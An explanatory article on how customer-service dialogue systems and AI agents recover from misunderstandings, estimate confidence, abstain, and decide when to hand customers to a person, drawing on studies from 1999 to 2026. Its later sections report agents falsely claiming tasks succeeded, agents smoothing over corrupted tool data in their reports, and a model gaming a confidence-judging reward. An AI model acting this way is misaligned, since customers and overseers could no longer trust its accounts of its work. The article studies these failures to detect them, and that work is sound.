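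The dealership may not have legally owed him this. UCDA, a used-car dealers' association, argues that there was no enforceable contract because Giacomelli had replied with a higher counteroffer.

A fixed list of actions would not have prevented this mistake if "make an offer" had been on the list with the amount left open. The dealership would also have had to restrict the amount, for example by taking it from a valuation table or having an employee approve it. With a bank agent, it likewise matters whether the agent may issue credits, how large they can be, and who has to confirm the reason.

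A Chinese court reached a different result from the Canadian tribunal in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had invented a university campus and promised a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports, and lost. One reason, according to Sixth Tone, was that the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf. The cases are hard to compare because Air Canada's bot was answering questions about the airline's own fares. A company that puts a bot on its support page probably wouldn't benefit from the Chinese ruling.

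### When a permitted action is the wrong one

A system with a closed list of actions will always do something the company allows, but it can still choose the wrong action for the customer. One customer of Wu and colleagues' platform asked whether to use a certain code from their account for a credential that seemed to require a different format. The agent sent an approved answer about anti-phishing codes, when the customer needed the one about trading passwords. Another customer had moved assets between accounts and could no longer see them. The agent sent an overly specific answer about transfers, when it should have asked what had happened.

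These are misunderstandings, so the program gets no error message. Approved text can make them harder to notice, because a polished answer to the wrong question looks as official as the right answer. The customer may be the only person who can notice the mistake, and a customer who doesn't know the difference between an anti-phishing code and a trading password may miss it.

The harm depends on which actions are on the list. The simulated bank agents that paid out on a customer's unverified claim also used a permitted action. A company can therefore limit the damage more by removing risky actions, or by requiring a person to approve them, than by simply shortening the list.

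### Requests that aren't on the list

The invented telecom company's menu has no option for cancelling a service. A caller who asked to cancel would still get a key sequence, because the model was instructed to select the most appropriate path and output only that. The model might choose a billing representative, who could probably help, or "upgrade your current service", which would infuriate the caller. The experiment couldn't measure this problem because every test request matched one of the menu's 23 end points.

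The list needs at least one option for requests that fit nowhere else. NatWest's agent can file a case as Inconclusive, but that helps only if someone then picks up the case. The financial platform's agent can ask a question or propose a transfer, and the platform also uses transfers to improve the list. The employee who takes over sees the customer's message next to the 50 entries the search found, and marks the one that would have answered it. If none would have, the company knows that either its search missed the answer or nobody has written one.

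Adding an entry is much easier than it was on the old phone lines. GPT-4.1-mini worked from a written list without any training calls, so adding a cancellation option would have taken one more line of text. Getting the system to choose the new entry at the right times may take longer, especially if that entry overlaps with others.

An agent can also use these exits too often. When a customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal", the financial platform's agent asked a general clarifying question, even though the company had an approved answer about withdrawal restrictions. Of the 117 training pairs, 53 taught the model to ask a question instead of giving a wrong answer, and 26 taught it to answer instead of asking an unnecessary question. None covered transfers, which depend mainly on fixed policy, and Wu and colleagues have not yet separately measured how often the agent transfers the right customers.

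## Narrowing the question after a misunderstanding

When a service doesn't understand a customer, it can repeat the question, ask a narrower one, list some answers, try a different question or pass the customer to a person. When it misunderstands the customer, it usually makes this choice only after the customer objects, and by then it may have taken several more steps based on the mistake.

### The recovery ladder

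Many phone systems repeat the question after the first failure, give help after the second, and transfer the caller after the third. This fixed sequence is easy to program and gets a struggling caller to a person fairly soon, but the system responds the same way whatever went wrong.

In Bohus and Rudnicky's room-reservation study, speech recognition errors caused 62% of the non-understandings. About 30% came from callers who asked for something the system couldn't do or used words missing from its grammar. The grammar included "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation", so asking a caller who said "erase reservation" to repeat the request would only produce the same failure. Callers knew from the briefing that they could say "help" at any time, but did so in only 7 of 226 sessions.

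Occasional failures to understand callers did little harm. Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that callers had a 90% chance of completing the task when the system failed to understand 10% of their turns, and a 52% chance when it failed on 30%. Misunderstandings did about 2.2 times as much harm as these non-understandings.

That ratio helps determine when a system should reject a doubtful answer and ask again. The room-reservation system rejected about 7 of every 100 turns because of low confidence. It had misunderstood roughly 4 of these and understood the other 3 correctly. The rejections probably helped overall, because turning four misunderstandings into non-understandings does more good than rejecting three correctly understood turns does harm.

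### Ten ways to recover

Bohus and Rudnicky gave their system ten possible responses to a non-understanding. For one group of participants, it picked a response at random. The table shows how often the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

| Response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Drop the question and try a different one | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation so far and give sample answers | 58.5% |
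| Give sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and give sample answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeat the question in a longer form | 37.7% |
| Say only that it didn't understand | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The system tried each response between 46 and 90 times, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. The top three did clearly better than the bottom four.

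Trying a different question often meant asking a narrower one. If the system couldn't tell whether a caller wanted a small or a large room, it stopped asking about size and suggested a particular room. This also interrupted runs of errors, since one failed turn made the next more likely to fail. But it works only when there is another way to finish the task. A bank, for example, still has to verify a caller's identity when its system doesn't catch their date of birth.

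Repeating the question, the first step, worked about half the time. If these rates held on every attempt, repeating the question and then giving full help would leave about 21 in every 100 callers still not understood, compared with about 15 if the system tried a different question before giving full help. Both figures are probably optimistic, because a failure is more likely after another failure.

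A second group of participants used the same system, except that Bohus listened in and chose each response within a second or two. Among native speakers of English, 85.2% of sessions succeeded in both groups. Among non-native speakers, 57.4% succeeded when Bohus chose and 31.6% when the system chose at random, or 44.1% overall. The improvement was large for the callers who needed it most, though the study had only 12 non-native speakers.

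The success rate for asking callers to repeat themselves changed the most, rising from 33.7% to 53.0% when Bohus chose when to ask. This may be because he could listen in, as an automated system can't, and mostly asked when the recogniser had missed something reasonable. Bohus and Rudnicky also trained a program to make these choices using information such as the noise level and the number of earlier failures. When Bohus's choice matched the one the program would have made, the system recovered 69.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% across all his choices. They point out that those may have been the easy cases.

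### Learning when to narrow the question

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, had a system learn from experience when to narrow its questions. Their system, NJFun, told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day.

NJFun had to choose how to ask for information and whether to confirm the answer. It could greet callers with "How may I help you?" or tell them to name an activity, and it had similar choices when it asked for the place or had to ask again. The options depended on seven facts about the call, including the recogniser's confidence, the number of times the system had asked, and whether there had been trouble earlier. These facts gave 62 possible states. The system had two reasonable choices in 42 of them, which makes 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

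To gather data, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls while NJFun chose at random. A call scored +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used the calls to estimate where each choice tended to lead, and then calculated its value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected score after taking action a in state s. R is the immediate score, which is zero until the call ends. P is the estimated probability of reaching state s′ next, and the sum runs over all such states. The last term is the expected score from s′ if the system makes the best choice available. A computer repeats the calculation until the values settle, so a call that ends well raises the value of a greeting made several turns earlier. In each state, the learned policy is to take the action with the higher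 value, or to choose at random if the two are equal.

Under the policy, the system started with an open question and narrowed it if it had to ask again. When it asked for the activity a second time, it listed the nine kinds it knew and accepted only those. When it asked for the place again, it usually let the caller add the time as well. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, though the cut-off varied.

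In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues trace one call under this policy. The caller answered the open greeting by asking for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser garbled the sentence but identified all three details with high confidence. NJFun accepted the activity without checking, asked the caller to confirm Lambertville and then the morning, and found a winery. It confirmed two details despite its high confidence in them, so the policy was not simply to confirm when unsure.

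NJFun made different choices in another call, which went badly. The caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope that morning, but the recogniser returned "zoo". NJFun asked whether the caller wanted a zoo, got the answer "no", and listed its activities, and the caller chose a historic site. Narrowing the question had worked so far, but NJFun then said, "Please give me more information," and the caller said nothing. It asked for the location, failed to get one, and moved on to the time of day. The caller answered "Stanhope", which the recogniser missed. NJFun eventually offered 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey, and the caller rated the call "bad".

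In the test, 21 other employees made 124 calls with the learned policy. They completed 64% of the tasks, up from 52% with random choices. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although a measure that gave partial credit improved significantly. Callers' satisfaction didn't change.

The gain came entirely from experienced callers. On each person's third to sixth tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, though that drop could be due to chance. People who rarely phone a company are more like callers on their first two tasks, so a policy trained on repeat callers may not suit them.

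Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with simpler ones using training calls that happened to follow each policy. Callers completed 10 of the 12 calls that matched the learned policy and 7 of the 11 in which NJFun always asked openly and always confirmed. This comparison is biased towards the learned policy because the same calls had helped to select it. In the actual test, the learned policy had a completion rate of 64%, the same as in those 11 calls. The NJFun results are decent evidence for asking openly and checking the answer, but they don't show that it was worth searching the trillions of other policies.

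### Searching the web or admitting failure

When Microsoft's assistant Cortana couldn't answer a request, it had no operator to hand the user to. It could either show web results or say that it hadn't understood and offer to search. In *Making Personal Digital Assistants Aware of What They Do Not Know* (2016), Khan and Sarikaya used 318,100 spoken requests from Cortana's logs to try to predict which response was better.

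Cortana had shown web results for all of these requests, and users clicked on a result 30.9% of the time. Khan and Sarikaya treated a click as a sign that searching the web was the right choice. By this measure, their best program, which used about 75 features of the request, chose correctly 65.5% of the time.

The reported accuracy of always admitting failure, 60.1%, must be wrong. If searching was right for 30.9% of the requests, admitting failure was right for the other 69.1%, which is higher than the program's accuracy. Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters here, though, because an assistant that never searched would fail everyone who had found something useful in the results.

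Human ratings are stronger evidence for the program. Judges looked at both screens for 2,500 requests and preferred web results for 48.9% of them. The program agreed with the judges 72.0% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always admitting failure and 59.8% for a rule based on the recogniser's confidence alone.

One user said "Set my alarm to 6:30 in the morning", and the recogniser returned "30 in the morning" with fairly high confidence. Searching the web for that phrase is pointless, but the remaining words still suggest an alarm, so asking "What time?" would probably have fixed the error. Khan and Sarikaya excluded requests made partway through a task from their study. They argued that showing web results at that point would make users lose their progress, and that Cortana should let them correct the error instead.

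### Whether language models recover

A language model almost always finds some interpretation of what the user says, so it may never trigger a recovery ladder. It has to detect on its own that an earlier interpretation was wrong, or respond well when the user points it out.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The 15 models they tested averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it.

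*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to misread intentions rather than a lack of ability, and reports a method that greatly reduces it. The 90% score partly supports this explanation, since the same models could do the work when they were told what the user wanted.

Newer models still have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), frontier models did worse in conversations where users clarified, rejected or revised something than on matched single requests, and the losses could persist or deepen as the conversations got longer. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the judge couldn't see all the earlier evidence, which may account for some of the drop. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions,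 GPT-5 scored 75.2 points on the first question and 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop isn't a clean measure of recovery either.

Objecting to an answer doesn't reliably help. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models maths problems, about half of them unsolvable, and then challenged their answers. GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers. A DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but it also abandoned 43% of its correct ones when asked "Are you sure?"

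The wording of the objection also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had wrongly answered an unsolvable problem, it corrected itself in 34–46% of cases after a neutral challenge, but in only 13% when the user suggested another wrong answer by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" A customer who suggests a wrong alternative can therefore make a correction less likely. These models are now old and were tested on maths problems rather than phone calls, but customers do ask support agents "Are you sure?"

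*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in simulated phone calls. The models read transcripts, some of which contained garbled words or sentences split across several messages. Six of the seven earned 82–89% of the available points for choosing the right operation, but only 65–78% for the details they entered, such as account numbers and dates. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.9 out of 100 overall.

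The study by Mishra and colleagues provides little evidence about recovery from misheard words. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios included damaged input, and 43 of those involved split sentences rather than garbled words. Only 32 to 40 scored calls per model tested repair, which Mishra and colleagues say is too few for general claims.

In the test, the simulated company system rejects any wrong value the model enters. A real courier company could similarly reject tracking numbers that don't exist, so that a misunderstanding produces an error the model can detect instead of going unnoticed. The model would still have to ask the caller for the number again rather than say that everything is confirmed. This check also wouldn't catch a wrong number that belonged to someone else's parcel.

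### Finding the earlier mistake

Suppose a customer asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it suggests will be wrong. When the customer rejects them, the assistant can tell that something is wrong but not what, especially if it has also recorded a price, an airport and an airline.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a separate program to find the wrong note. It estimates how likely each possible flight is to be the one the customer wants, given the notes and the rejection. Each note's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. If flights after 6 p.m. have 80% of the probability, "before 6 p.m." has an 80% chance of being the mistake. The program deletes notes with high scores, asks the customer about those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

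They tested this in a guessing game, with a small language model asking the questions and simulating the user. After a wrong guess, the program needed about 8 more turns on average to reach the right answer. Starting over took about 42, and checking the notes one by one, beginning with the most recent, took about 20. The program also did much better than the same small model did when asked to find its own mistake.

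Starting over was less of a disadvantage in a second test, where simulated customers looked for things like a cheap hotel in the east of a city. It took 3.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for the program. Starting over is reasonable when a service needs only a few details, as NJFun did, but less so when a customer would have to repeat a twenty-minute explanation of a disputed charge.

The method works only with a list of everything the user might want, which a flight database can supply but a general-purpose assistant usually can't. It also assumes that users don't change their minds, so it would treat a new preference as an earlier error.

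### Open questions and offered options

Newer work on clarifying questions seems to go against NJFun's policy of narrowing. In *GuessingGame* (2025), models learned more from open questions than from closed ones, but rarely asked open questions unless told to. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that, in a study with human participants, an assistant trained to clarify produced results closer to the target and asked fewer yes/no questions.

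These results probably conflict less than they appear to. NJFun narrowed its questions partly because its speech recogniser made fewer errors when limited to fewer possible answers. A model that reads typed text has no speech to recognise, and an open answer gives it more information. Sample answers should still help people who don't know what the system can do.

Offering options has a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions with two options each, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone then received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

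People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They accepted 76% of the good recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%, and spent 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant had tailored its answers to their preferences, while the other group got options picked at random. But the tailoring doesn't explain why they accepted more answers that broke a requirement shown on the same screen.

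People were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations with such errors, and 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this choice but took two weeks, past their one-week deadline. A confirmation that repeated both the preference and the deadline might have made the error easier to spot, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one.

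## Detecting that the system is likely to fail

To restrict what users can say or hand them over to a person in time, a service needs some sign that the conversation is going wrong. One sign is a low confidence score from the recogniser. Others are that the system has had to repeat a question, or that the customer objects, says the same thing again or gets angry. With a language model, developers can also generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, or ask the model how likely it is to be right.

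All of these work best when trouble is already visible, and much less well when the system has made a mistake but nothing looks wrong.

### Sending doubtful calls to an operator

Chu-Carroll and Carpenter (1999), in *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing*, built a router for a bank's call centre with 23 destinations. The router could route a call, ask a follow-up question or hand the call to an operator. It passed the caller to an operator when a request fitted no destination, or when the request fitted several and the router couldn't form a useful question.

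The router represented each request as a list of numbers based on its words and compared it with a list for each destination, built from past calls. The same similarity score was stronger evidence of a correct match for some destinations than for others, so Chu-Carroll and Carpenter gave each destination its own curve, 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)), where x is the similarity score and a and b are fitted to past calls. The curve's value approximates the probability that the call belongs to that destination.

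For "I am calling to apply for a new car loan", the raw similarity was 0.979 for the department that handles new loans and 0.260 for the one that handles existing loans. The fitted scores were 0.913 and 0.035. The router kept every destination with a fitted score above 0.2, so only the right department remained.

They tested the router on 389 calls, once with human transcripts and once with a speech recogniser that had a 23% error rate.

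| Outcome | Human transcripts | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct destination | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Wrong destination | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Passed to an operator | 10.2% | 9.3% |

Of the calls it kept, the router sent 93.8% to the right place when it worked from transcripts. With speech, this fell by four to five points, to about 89%. The speech figures are probably slightly too high, because Chu-Carroll and Carpenter could test the follow-up questions only on transcripts.

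The recogniser dropped 12–17% of the terms the router used and added a few that callers never said. Misrouted calls nearly doubled, but the router did not pass more calls to the operator, because a garbled request can look like a clear request for something else.

A service can usually raise its accuracy by lowering its *coverage*, the share of requests it handles itself. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter cite results for AT&T's "How May I Help You?" router. With transcripts, it was right on 84% of the calls it kept when it rejected 10%, and on 94% when it rejected 40%. With speech, increasing rejections from 12% to 40% raised accuracy only from 78% to 83%. The router would have got about 19 of the extra 28 rejected calls per hundred right. The operators at the bank also seem to have misrouted at least 5–10% of calls.

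### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average confidence. The best possible error is zero. If half the answers come with 90% confidence but only 70% of those are right, and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.10.

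Good calibration isn't enough to decide which calls to transfer. A router that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every call has a calibration error of zero, but its score can't separate the bad calls from the good ones. The usual measure of how well a score does this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

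### Predicting trouble early in a call

A single low score may not mean much, so AT&T researchers tried to predict from several signals whether a whole call would fail (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002, *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*). They used 4,692 calls from real customers to the "How May I Help You?" system. They counted a call as a problem if the caller hung up, a person monitoring the call took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. About a third of calls were problems, so a program that always predicted success would be right 67.1% of the time.

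| Information used | After one exchange | After two exchanges | After the whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict success) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Automatic signals | 70.1% | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| Signals not specific to AT&T's tasks, plus a prediction of whether the system understood | 69.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| Automatic signals, plus a human label of whether the system understood | 75.6% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

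The first exchange helped very little, while the second added about ten points. The figures for the whole call are higher, but once the call is over it is too late to transfer anyone.

After two exchanges, one version of the program flagged 20% of calls. About 80% of those flags were correct, and they caught half of all the problem calls. In a thousand calls, about 200 would be transferred, 160 of them justifiably, and about 170 other problem calls would stay with the system.

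The program learned readable if-then rules. One flagged calls where the system got no usable recognition result from the caller's second answer. Another flagged long answers that the system had mistaken for requests to place a call. The rules did not use counts of repeated questions, perhaps because two exchanges allow few repeats.

The program did much worse on silent failures, where the system completed the wrong task. It flagged only 31.5% of these calls, compared with 64.4% of those that ended in a hang-up and 58.7% of those a person took over. In one call, the customer said, "I wanta find out how much my bill's worth." The system interpreted this as a request to bill a call to another number, collected two phone numbers, placed the call and thanked the customer.

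A related program, which judged whether the system had understood each turn, had the same weakness. It caught 98.5% of the turns where the recogniser had received nothing, 70.6% of those where the system had the wrong task, and 22.7% of those where the task was right but a card or phone number was wrong.

Walker and colleagues suspected that silent failures were too rare in the training data. They retrained the program on equal numbers of silent failures and successful calls, and it then caught 85 of 108 silent failures. They concluded that these failures aren't inherently harder to predict. That seems too optimistic, because the new program also flagged 39% of the successful calls. At that rate, the original test set would have produced about 226 false alarms alongside the 85 correct ones.

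### Repetition and corrections

Callers who notice a misunderstanding often repeat themselves more slowly and distinctly, which makes recognition worse because recognisers weren't trained on such speech. But this change in speech can also help the system detect its mistake. In earlier work that Walker and colleagues review, Levow trained a program to distinguish corrections from first attempts, mostly by duration. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers found that people rejecting a system's interpretation gave longer answers and used words like "no".

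A caller's anger can come too late to be a useful warning. In one of the AT&T calls, the system asked for the reason for a credit, didn't understand the answer, and asked again. The caller responded with impatient humming and hung up at the next question.

Repetition is still a useful sign of failure in language-model agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents in a simulated household, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. For the smaller agent, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.651. For a larger agent, the scores were closer, at 0.683 and 0.653. A support service could count steps without access to the model.

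### Asking a model how sure it is

Language models usually overestimate their own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested on 1,140 programming tasks overestimated its success, though successive Claude models were less overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

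Newer models can still be confidently wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna multiple-choice legal questions. When none of the options was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29. Ignoring answers with less than 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but finding that threshold required questions with known answers.

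A threshold that works for one model may also fail for the next. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a chart-reading quiz:

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so small differences mean little. But a company that switched from the first model to the third would see the same average confidence and over five times as many errors.

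The wording of an instruction can affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. At a threshold of 100%, a model that follows the instruction should never answer. The researchers tried 20 wordings with Gemma 3 27B, and only 13 made it decline more than 80% of the time.

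### Whether current models decline to answer

*Abstention* means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests it with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining counts as zero. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 out of 100, even though an October revision had removed questions that had become too easy.

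Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half, instead of declining or answering only in part. The equivalent figure was 4% for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A low figure is easier to achieve by declining often than by knowing a lot. A company that can transfer customers to a person might reasonably prefer a Gemini model, even though Claude has the higher score.

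Training can improve abstention, but it can easily reward the wrong thing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an early scheme that ranked answers from confident and correct down to plainly wrong, with hedged answers and abstention in between. A judge inferred the model's confidence from its wording, and the model learned to exploit this. After the developers moved away from the scheme, confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same.

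A system that knows obscure facts can still fail, because many support requests can't be answered as worded. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that includes questions with false premises, several possible meanings, or answers that have changed. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench's creators found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

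*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pictures, each with an instruction for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. An automated support agent faces much the same ambiguity when a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". Instead of helping, more reasoning effort lowered the overall rate at which models in the GPT-5.4 family declined.

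### Confidently wrong answers

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked out how such errors affect a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The handover is to another model, but the reasoning also applies to handing over to a person. Once the small model has finished, escalating is worthwhile if:

γ + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L

Shaikh sets the penalty for escalating to the larger model (γ) at 0.15, the larger model's chance of being right (q) at 0.90, and the penalty for a wrong answer (L) at 1. With these values, the system should escalate when the small model's estimated chance of being right (b) is below 0.75. Earlier in the answer, it may be better to wait for more evidence.

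Shaikh simulated 40,000 questions, of which the small model got 60% right, and then made some of its failures produce the same signals as successes. When 30% of the failures were disguised this way, the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% and the system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, even though the small model failed as often as before.

Shaikh's simulation setup determined the direction of this result, so the result mainly shows how large the effect can be. The accuracy figures are higher than real systems would achieve, because the simulated larger model did equally well on easy and hard questions.

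In a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, the estimate reached an AUROC of 0.758 by the end of the answer. Partway through the answers, the small model's word-by-word uncertainty was briefly lower on failures than on successes. Escalating 37% of the tasks raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%. Shaikh reports that this took no more computing than using the small model alone, but that comparison counts generated tokens (pieces of text), and the larger model uses more computing to produce each one. Escalation couldn't have fixed 43 of the small model's 97 failures, because the larger model failed on those tasks too.

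Comparing several answers can similarly miss errors that a model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had got wrong, had the models answer each one 15 more times, and separated errors that varied from errors that were the same every time. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a standard measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than chance (0.5).

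Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many that stayed the same. This supports the earlier hypothesis that a larger share of better models' failures could be silent, although Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024. There is no obvious reason why size alone would fix this, since a model that has firmly learned something false will give the same wrong answer each time.

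### Failures that look like successes

An agent can also report that it has done something when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight families of models on τ²-Bench. False reports of success made up 44–52% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

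*GAUGE* (2026) gives a retail example. A simulated customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent replied, "Both modifications have been completed successfully," and the customer left satisfied. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, but one order had not changed. A human panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

A detector trained on hang-ups, complaints and repeated questions will find none of them in a conversation like this, because the customer has no reason to object until the wrong shirt arrives. If the company labels its training data by how conversations ended, the detector will learn to classify this one as a success. Walker and colleagues could count silent failures only because people had transcribed the calls and labelled what each customer wanted.

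### Outside checks

Catching such errors requires information that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, and the company's database often already has it. After the agent reported success, a program could have listed the customer's pending T-shirt orders and found the unchanged one. In the simulated bank, ordinary code could have blocked the credits while the dispute was still under review.

Records of the agent's actions also help. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, a detector that used the sequence of software calls identified false success with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Language models acting as judges did poorly at detecting false success, even when they were instructed to verify that changes had been made.

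A database check can't show whether the system identified the right task. In the AT&T call about the bill, the records would have shown that the system placed a call exactly as planned. To catch the error, the system would have had to ask the caller, "Do you want to place a call?"

An agent may not notice when its tools return bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents missed silently corrupted data in 41% of trials, and sometimes smoothed over the inconsistency in their reports to the user. Across the faults tested, reasoning models noticed problems about nine percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but were better at changing their plans.

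A second model can help detect errors because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. They also trained a detector on a model's internal activity. On science questions, adding a second model's activity raised the detector's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

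Whether the second model catches a mistake also depends on what it can see. In another *GAUGE* example, a maths tutor's working implied 330 passes between players, but the tutor gave the answer as 165. A person rated the session 10 out of 10, while a model judge gave it 1 out of 7. But the judge gave the T-shirt conversation full marks, because the mistake was in the database and not in the text.

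Automatic checks also cover only what their designers thought of. Wei Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant with 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, most of which kept passing while it failed silently. About 70% of those failures came to light when a person looked at the assistant's output. The study covers only one system. A bank can't have someone read every chat, but staff could review a random sample, including chats where nothing seemed to go wrong.

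## Deciding when to transfer to a person

If a system has a 60% chance of solving a customer's problem, whether it should keep trying or transfer the customer to a person at once depends on how long each option takes and how much harm a failure would do.

### Comparing the two times

Take a customer who only wants to finish quickly, and assume that someone always notices when the system fails. Let b be the time the system needs for its attempt, and H the total time it takes to be served by a person, including the wait. If the system transfers the customer now, the customer spends H. If it continues, the customer spends b, and after a failure spends H as well. With a chance of success p, the expected time is:

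b + (1 − p)H

If an attempt by the system takes time b and succeeds with probability p, and a person would take time H, trying the system first reduces the expected total time when p is greater than b/H. If the attempt takes 40 seconds and a person would take 60, the system should continue only if its chance of success is above 67%. If a person would take 200 seconds, the chance only needs to be above 20%. A system with a 60% chance should therefore transfer the customer in the first case and keep trying in the second, even though the request is the same. A fixed rule, such as transferring after the third failure, doesn't account for these differences in time.

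### Adding failures that nobody notices

After a silent failure, the customer leaves without seeing a person and pays for the mistake later. Let d be the share of failures that someone catches and L the cost of an uncaught one, in seconds of the customer's time. Continuing now costs:

b + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system succeeds 90% of the time, its attempt takes 40 seconds, a person would take 200 seconds, and someone catches half of the failures and sends them to a person. If an uncaught failure adds 2,000 seconds, continuing takes 40 + 10 + 100 = 150 seconds on average, less than the 200 for a transfer. If it adds 4,000 seconds, continuing takes 250 on average, so the system should transfer the customer despite its 90% success rate.

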